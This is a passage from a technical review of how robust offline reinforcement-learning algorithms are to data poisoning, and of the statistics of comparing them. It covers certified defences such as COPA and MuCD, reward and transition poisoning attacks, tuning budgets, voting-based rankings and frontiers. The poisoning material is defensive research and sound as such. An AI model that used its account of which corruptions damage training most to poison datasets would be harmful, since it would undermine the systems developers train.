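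Random noise can do more damage than an attack called adversarial. In seven of the ten comparisons between the two in the table above, the algorithm scores clearly higher under adversarial corruption. The adversarial attack tries to lower the estimates of a trained value function, which evidently isn't the most effective way to disrupt the training of a new policy.

An attack can also suit one algorithm better than another. Qiu and colleagues derive theirs from the error in ordinary Q-learning, which compares a Q-value with the best Q-value in the next state. CQL uses that kind of estimate, but IQL is designed not to evaluate actions outside the data. At the three least damaging settings, the earlier attack, which targets transitions with large errors, harms IQL less than changing random transitions does. IQL may therefore appear robust partly because the attack is poorly matched to it.

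Zhou and colleagues provide some evidence that their attack does not depend on such a match. One version of the attack uses features from a trained agent. Even when those features come from a mismatched network, an algorithm called AWAC loses 85% of its reward on Walker2D. The four main algorithms lose 90% to 93% under the version with features. But tuning still matters, because CQL's loss varies between 78% and 86% depending on one internal setting of the attack. If a study tunes that setting on CQL and then uses it for every algorithm, CQL may look worse than it should.

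The environment can make an attack look weak too. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* classes some linear environments as robust, meaning that an attacker must change the rewards a lot to mislead even a standard online algorithm with no defence. A failed reward attack in one of these environments would be weak evidence that the algorithm itself is robust.

None of these comparisons of several algorithms includes certificates, so they give only upper bounds on each algorithm's worst-case reward. In Qiu and colleagues' most damaging setting, that bound is 1,197 for IQL and 681 for CQL. An undiscovered attack might reduce either algorithm's reward to zero, so these results don't prove that IQL has the higher worst-case reward.

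Combining these attacks with MuCD's certificates would not fill the gap, because the attacks and certificates use different measures of how much data is changed. MuCD has a reward bound for IQL with 20% of trajectories poisoned, or 400 of the 2,000 trajectories in a dataset of its size. Zhou and colleagues change 1% of the data on Half Cheetah, in short passages that are five steps long in most experiments. In a dataset the size of MuCD's, with 2 million transitions, 1% of the data makes 4,000 five-step passages, enough to affect every trajectory, so the bound does not cover the attack. Liu and colleagues report that transition-level certificates tolerate about ten times as many changes for the same reward bound, or roughly 4,000 transitions here, but the attack would change 20,000.

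## Statistical studies of benchmarks and scores combined across environments

The algorithms' ranking varies by environment in both certificates and attack experiments. Benchmarks usually handle this by combining each algorithm's results into one score. For COPA's average thresholds under PARL with 50 partitions, C51 ranks first under every combining method, but the order of DQN and QR-DQN depends on the method.

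### Combining nine thresholds

| | DQN | QR-DQN | C51 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 16.78 | 16.79 | 16.82 |
| Breakout | 2.07 | 2.12 | 2.43 |
| Highway | 7.16 | 6.52 | 7.95 |
| Mean | 8.67 | 8.48 | 9.07 |
| Mean without Highway | 9.43 | 9.46 | 9.63 |
| Mean after dividing by DQN's threshold | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.10 |
| Mean rank (lower is better) | 2.67 | 2.33 | 1.00 |

DQN has a higher unweighted mean threshold than QR-DQN, although QR-DQN has the higher threshold in two of the three environments. DQN's mean is higher because its lead of 0.64 trajectories in Highway outweighs its deficits of 0.01 in Freeway and 0.05 in Breakout. If the two Atari games have equal weight, QR-DQN has the higher weighted mean only when Highway's weight is below about 4.5%.

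The mean rank uses only the order of the algorithms within each environment, so a lead of 0.01 in Freeway counts as much as a lead of 0.64 in Highway. QR-DQN moves ahead as a result.

DQN stays ahead under two ways of rescaling the thresholds. Dividing by the ceiling of 25 doesn't change their relative sizes, because all nine thresholds share it. Dividing by DQN's threshold in the same environment gives a 10% difference in Breakout the same weight as a 10% difference in Freeway.

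C51 has the highest threshold in every environment, so it ranks first under any set of positive weights. The method of combining scores can change the order of two algorithms only if each has a higher threshold than the other in at least one environment.

### Repeating the training and the partitioning

Wu and colleagues print a deviation beside each threshold, 1.58 for DQN in Highway and 1.46 for C51. If these are standard deviations over the 20 episodes, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is

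√( (1.58² + 1.46²) / 20 ) ≈ 0.48.

C51's lead of 0.79 is then about 1.6 standard errors, which is too small to rule out chance. Its lead over DQN is 0.3 standard errors in Freeway and 5.3 in Breakout. DQN's lead over QR-DQN in the plain mean is 0.19, or about 1.2 standard errors.

Even the Breakout figure reflects only one source of randomness, because the 20 episodes vary the environment but not the training. A certificate describes one trained policy, so it doesn't require repeated training. But the claim that C51 is more robust than DQN does, because it is about the policies the two algorithms would usually produce with other random seeds and other partitions of the data.

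Repeating the training could matter far more than repeating the episodes. Suppose each of fifty subpolicies has a 10% chance of failing to learn, and a failed subpolicy always votes for the runner-up. Each failure then lowers the PARL threshold by 1, so the threshold has a standard deviation of about 2.1 across training runs, about fifty times C51's lead in Freeway. The variation may be much smaller in Highway, where Wu and colleagues show training curves only for subpolicies that learned well.

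Repeated partitioning would show how much the results depend on which trajectories share a part. The developer needs a new hash function for this, because adding a constant to the sum of pixel values would only renumber the parts and leave the same trajectories together. Retraining on the same parts with new seeds measures the effect of training alone, while retraining on new parts measures the combined effect of training and partitioning.

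Five repetitions of the Atari experiments with 50 partitions would require 1,500 subpolicies instead of 300. The variation in results could be estimated with less computation from the votes that COPA already records. The developer would draw 50 subpolicies at random from the existing 50, allowing duplicates, recompute the average threshold, and repeat this many times. Each subpolicy has its own data and training run, so the spread of these averages would roughly reflect variation in both, but not the variation from collecting an entirely new dataset.

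### Interquartile means and performance profiles

Chance in training also distorts comparisons of ordinary game scores. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) trained five algorithms 100 times each on Atari 100k, a benchmark that allows two to three hours of play in each of 26 games. Most earlier results on this benchmark came from three or five runs, so they repeatedly drew small sets of runs from each algorithm's 100 to see how much a published score could have differed.

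Papers on Atari 100k usually report the median score across games. Agarwal and colleagues needed 25 runs per game to reliably detect a 25% improvement in the median, and 100 runs per game to detect a 10% improvement. The median is also biased when there are few runs. The expected median for an algorithm called SPR differs by 0.03 points between five runs and 100, which is over a third of SPR's 0.08-point lead over a competitor.

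"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" recommends the *interquartile mean*, which discards the lowest and highest quarters of runs across all games and averages the rest. It has much narrower confidence intervals than the median, and a few games with extreme scores can't dominate it. The paper computes each interval by repeatedly resampling the runs within each game, recalculating the score each time, and taking the middle 95% of the results. This works well with about ten runs per game, but with three runs the intervals are too narrow.

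COPA's results appear to come from single training runs, so resampling them cannot show how much scores vary between runs. With more runs, resampling would give a confidence interval, but it would apply only to the three environments tested and would not predict how the algorithms would rank in a fourth.

The interquartile mean of raw thresholds would also weight the environments unevenly. In the worked example, each algorithm has 60 episode averages. Judging by the reported deviations, the 20 lowest come from Breakout and the 20 highest from Freeway. Discarding 15 at each end leaves 5 from Breakout, 5 from Freeway and all 20 from Highway. Highway would get two thirds of the weight only because its thresholds lie in the middle. Agarwal and colleagues avoid this problem on Atari by rescaling scores so that a random player gets 0 and an average human gets 1. Certified thresholds have no such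 reference points, since even a useless policy can reach the ceiling.

A *performance profile* keeps more of the information by giving, for every score, the share of runs that score higher. COPA's stability ratio has the same form, with time steps instead of runs and the poisoning size K instead of the score. Agarwal and colleagues rarely find that one algorithm's profile lies above another's at every score in benchmarks with many tasks.

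Their results include two of COPA's algorithms, DQN and C51, trained online on 55 Atari games with five runs per game. The intervals for C51 and DQN with the Adam optimizer overlap considerably, although researchers had considered C51 substantially better. These results are game scores rather than certificates, but if 275 runs per algorithm leave the order in doubt, one training run in each of three environments is weak evidence for small differences in robustness.

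### Tuning budgets

An algorithm's result also depends on how many settings its developers try. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov (2021), in *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work*, define the *online evaluation budget* as the number of trained policies that a developer can test in the real environment before choosing one. They use published results for many settings to calculate the expected reward of the best of B policies chosen at random.

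For example, if three settings score 10, 20 and 30 points, the expected result for B = 1 is 20. For B = 2, the same setting can be drawn twice. The better of the two draws scores 10 with probability 1/9, 20 with probability 3/9 and 30 with probability 5/9, so the expected result is 24.4.

The table shows four of the seven algorithms that they compare on Hopper. BREMEN and CRR are two further offline algorithms.

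| Algorithm | Settings tried | B = 1 | B = 2 | B = 3 | B = 4 | B = 8 | All settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 3 | 1,794 | 2,057 | 2,179 | – | – | 2,179 |
| CQL | 30 | 1,773 | 1,954 | 2,072 | 2,161 | 2,391 | 2,832 |
| CRR | 12 | 1,013 | 1,339 | 1,477 | 1,545 | 1,636 | 1,668 |
| BREMEN | 12 | 883 | 1,148 | 1,318 | 1,439 | 1,691 | 1,795 |

Kurenkov and Kolesnikov find that behaviour cloning does best with a budget of up to four policies. CQL is well ahead of it at the largest budget, partly because ten times as many settings were tried for CQL. CRR and BREMEN also change places as the budget grows. A paper that reported only the largest budget would miss these changes in ranking.

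The same effect could produce a difference in certificates between two equally robust algorithms. Suppose their average thresholds vary from setting to setting with a standard deviation of 1 trajectory. If the values are normally distributed, the best of three settings will be, on average, 0.85 above the mean, and the best of thirty will be 2.04 above it. The algorithm tuned over thirty settings would then appear to lead by 1.2 trajectories, more than C51's lead over DQN in Highway.

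Wu and colleagues avoided this by using one published configuration for each algorithm, but other settings could change the order.

In *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*, Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025) included tuning in their comparison of algorithms. They defined a method as an algorithm and a range for each of its settings, with the same ranges used for every dataset. For each of ten algorithms on each of nine datasets, they trained 20 policies with settings drawn from these ranges. They simulated a developer who has eight of the policies and tests one per episode, choosing it by a rule that favours policies with promising or uncertain results. They repeated the simulation 500 times.

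No algorithm was consistently best. ReBRAC, which keeps its policy close to the recorded actions, ranked first on five datasets for at least one testing budget, and IQL on four. On the datasets outside simulated locomotion, the three algorithms that learn a model of the environment never ranked above sixth.

Testing more policies sometimes led to a worse choice. On one Hopper dataset, some ReBRAC policies had a lower average reward than others but a higher reward in their best episode. When the developer had seen only one episode of each policy, a lucky result could make one of these "distractor" policies look best. This mistake at first became more likely as the developer tested more policies.

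Jackson and colleagues also found large differences in code between algorithms that should differ in only one component. They rewrote the algorithms with as few differences as possible and combined most of their components in one program. Replacing only one term in ReBRAC with its counterpart from IQL gave better results than ReBRAC at every budget on six of the nine datasets. Researchers who compared DQN and C51 in such a program could attribute a difference in thresholds to the way C51 represents returns.

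Their code also makes repeated training more practical because it runs faster. One million updates of IQL take 4 minutes on a single GPU, compared with 65 minutes in an earlier library. Training fifty policies five times each would take about 17 hours instead of 11 days, although private training or Atari images would increase the time.

### Tuning can invalidate a certificate

Unequal tuning makes comparisons between algorithms unfair, and when the scores are certificates, tuning can also invalidate the proof. Suppose a developer trains fifty subpolicies under each of eight configurations and deploys the configuration with the highest average threshold. One poisoned trajectory changes at most one subpolicy in each configuration, but that may change which configuration has the highest average. All fifty deployed subpolicies would then change, whereas COPA's proof assumes that one poisoned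 trajectory changes at most one.

The developer can avoid this by choosing the configuration on separate data that the attacker cannot alter, or by tuning each subpolicy on only its own part of the dataset, which makes tuning part of that subpolicy's training. The same restriction applies to choosing the best hash function, random seed or training checkpoint after seeing the results. In MuCD, every extra training run that influences the choice can add to the privacy loss, so the proof must account for those runs too.

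Developers are also tempted to tune for action thresholds, because they can compute them on recorded states and tune without limit, while checking that the chosen policy still earns a good clean reward uses up the online budget.

### Environments as voters

Ranking by votes avoids adding up thresholds on different scales. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) treats each task as a voter that ranks the agents by their performance on it. An agent that beats each of the others on a majority of tasks is a *Condorcet winner*. In the worked example, C51 is the Condorcet winner, and QR-DQN beats DQN by two environments to one.

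Majority voting breaks down when COPA uses 30 partitions instead of 50. Under PARL, the three environments rank the algorithms as follows:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | DQN (9.90) | QR-DQN (9.87) | C51 (9.57) |
| Breakout | QR-DQN (1.38) | C51 (1.10) | DQN (1.08) |
| Highway | C51 (4.97) | DQN (4.38) | QR-DQN (4.18) |

DQN beats QR-DQN in Freeway and Highway, QR-DQN beats C51 in Freeway and Breakout, and C51 beats DQN in Breakout and Highway. These majority preferences form a cycle, so every algorithm loses to one of the others, and all three have a mean rank of exactly 2. The same cycle appears under DPARL with 30 partitions. C51 is the Condorcet winner in the other four combinations of protocol and partition number.

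This cycle depends on tiny differences. QR-DQN would become the Condorcet winner if it gained 0.04 in Freeway, and DQN would if it instead gained 0.03 in Breakout. The more elaborate Kemeny-Young method, which *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents* (2024) describes, doesn't settle the ranking either. It picks the order that agrees with the most pairwise votes, and it always puts a Condorcet winner first if there is one. Here three orders tie with five of the nine votes each, and each has a different algorithm in first place.

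Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, find that such circles are common in benchmarks with several measures. They compared 23 language models on tests in 57 subjects and treated each measure of accuracy or efficiency as a vote on the models. In 51 subjects, they found three measures whose majority preferences formed a circle.

Combining ranks always gives an order, apart from ties, but the order of two algorithms can depend on which others are included. In the 30-partition example, DQN, QR-DQN and C51 tie on mean rank. Removing C51 puts DQN ahead of QR-DQN, removing DQN puts QR-DQN ahead of C51, and removing QR-DQN puts C51 ahead of DQN.

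Adding algorithms to a comparison can reverse the order of those already in it. Suppose researchers add two algorithms to the 50-partition example, and these take the last two places in Freeway and Breakout but rank between DQN and QR-DQN in Highway. DQN's mean rank stays at 2.67, while QR-DQN's worsens from 2.33 to 3.00, although neither algorithm's thresholds have changed. Gordienko and colleagues found such reversals in 44 of the 57 subjects after adding a single model.

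Voting rules differ in how often adding a new system changes the order of the existing ones. In *Vote'n'Rank*, Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022) counted these changes while adding systems one at a time to the leaderboards of two language benchmarks. On GLUE, which has 30 systems, the Borda rule (equivalent to the mean rank) averaged 7.96 changes, and the Copeland rule, which subtracts each system's pairwise losses from its wins, averaged 2.76. The plain mean had none, because a new system doesn't affect the averages of the others. On SuperGLUE, a harder benchmark with 22 systems, the Copeland rule and the mean chose different winners.

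Arrow's theorem explains why no rule avoids all of these problems. It applies to any rule that turns every possible combination of rankings of three or more algorithms into one consistent ranking. Such a rule cannot meet all three of these conditions:

- If every environment ranks one algorithm above another, the combined ranking does too.
- The order of two algorithms depends only on how each environment orders those two.
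- No single environment always decides the result.

The theorem allows exceptions when the rankings follow a pattern. Gordienko and colleagues show that majority voting is consistent if the candidates can be arranged in a line so that each voter has one favourite and likes the others less the further they are from it. With three algorithms, this requires that one of them does not come last in any environment. Under PARL, C51 meets this condition with 50 partitions, but with 30 partitions no algorithm does, because each comes last in one environment.

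Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015) show in *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?* that the statistical significance of a difference between two algorithms can also depend on which others the study includes. They recommend tests that use only the two algorithms being compared, such as the sign test, which counts the environments each one wins. With three environments, the two-sided p-value is 0.25 even if one algorithm wins them all. An algorithm that wins every environment needs at least six of them to get below 0.05. Agarwal and colleagues advise against such cut-offs and prefer to report the size of a difference with an interval.

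*Partial Rankings of Optimizers* (2024) notes that votes also discard the size of each difference. Most benchmarking schemes still aim for a complete order. In the 50-partition example, a partial ranking would place C51 above DQN and QR-DQN and leave those two unordered. With 30 partitions, it would leave all three unordered.

When one candidate is strong enough, the choice of rule does not change the winner. Nine voting rules had all ranked Rainbow, a successor to DQN, first in a set of Atari results, and *Nash without Numbers* (2026) finds that it remains the strongest agent in those results even if an adversary chooses how much each game counts. C51's average threshold passes a similar test in the 50-partition example, though only for the point estimates.

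### Tables, curves and the frontier

With only three environments, a table by environment is hardly longer than a combined ranking. It lets readers apply their own weights and see that DQN's lead over QR-DQN comes from Highway alone. An interval beside each threshold would also show that the Freeway differences are negligible.

Wu and colleagues plot both the stability ratio and the reward bound against poisoning size, which shows detail that an average would hide. A reader can compare the algorithms' curves at one poisoning size, or find how much poisoning each algorithm withstands at the same stability ratio. Averaging the curves across environments would lose much of this detail. At K = 15, for example, Breakout contributes almost nothing, so the average mostly reflects Freeway.

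Neither form deals with clean reward unless the plot shows it too. A *frontier* does this by keeping every policy that no other policy beats on one measure without doing worse on the other. It extends the comparison at equal clean reward to the whole range of rewards. For COPA, each environment has 18 candidates, from three algorithms, three protocols and two partition numbers. Only these remain:

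| Environment | Policy | Average threshold | Clean reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | QR-DQN, TPARL, 50 partitions | 17.31 | 12.80 |
| | C51, DPARL, 50 partitions | 17.61 | 11.95 |
| Breakout | QR-DQN, PARL, 30 partitions | 1.38 | 76.50 |
| | QR-DQN, PARL, 50 partitions | 2.12 | 62.80 |
| | C51, PARL, 50 partitions | 2.43 | 60.55 |
| Highway | DQN, PARL, 50 partitions | 7.16 | 29.05 |
| | C51, PARL, 50 partitions | 7.95 | 27.44 |

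C51 is on the frontier in all three environments, with the highest threshold and the lowest clean reward in each. In Highway, choosing C51 over DQN adds 0.79 trajectories of protection and lowers reward by 1.61 points. QR-DQN is on the frontier in Freeway and Breakout because of its clean reward, which the average thresholds do not measure.

The frontier has the same statistical problems as any other selection of the best results. QR-DQN's reward of 76.50 in Breakout has a standard deviation of 79.76, so its standard error over 20 episodes is about 18 points. Picking the highest of several noisy values also tends to overstate the selected policy's true performance. A fair comparison would plot each point with intervals along both axes and evaluate the selected policies again in new episodes.

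A frontier also becomes less useful as measures are added, because it rules out fewer policies. If clean reward, average threshold, reward bound and computing time were all separate measures, most policies would beat each of the others on at least one.

### The case for one score

A developer who needs one algorithm for several tasks must weigh the tasks against each other. Publishing a combined score makes the weights explicit, whereas readers of a large table may each apply different weights without noticing.

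A combined score can also show a difference that isn't clear in any single environment. This is one reason Agarwal and colleagues recommend aggregate scores when each task has only a few runs. In the worked example, C51's lead over DQN is 1.6 standard errors in Highway and 0.3 in Freeway, but its lead in the plain mean is 0.40, or about 2.4 standard errors. The calculation omits variation from training and partitioning.

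Choosing the score before the experiment also limits selective reporting. COPA's results cover three environments, three protocols, several partition numbers and two criteria, so a supporter of almost any algorithm could pick out results that favour it. They could also pick the score that suits their algorithm once the results are in, since the plain mean and the mean rank favour different algorithms.

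For a single task, a reward bound gives a more meaningful score than an average threshold. If the developer can estimate how likely each poisoning size is, the score can be the average guaranteed reward, weighted by those probabilities. In the three-step game described earlier, the policy is guaranteed 6 points up to size 2 and 1 point at sizes 3 and 4. It would score 5.5 if there were a 90% chance of no attack and a 10% chance of an attack of size 3. An algorithm that guaranteed 5 points at all these sizes would score 5.0 and rank lower, but the order would reverse if the chance of the attack rose above 20%. The developer would have to justify that probability, and a deliberate attacker could make it wrong by choosing a size the developer considered unlikely.
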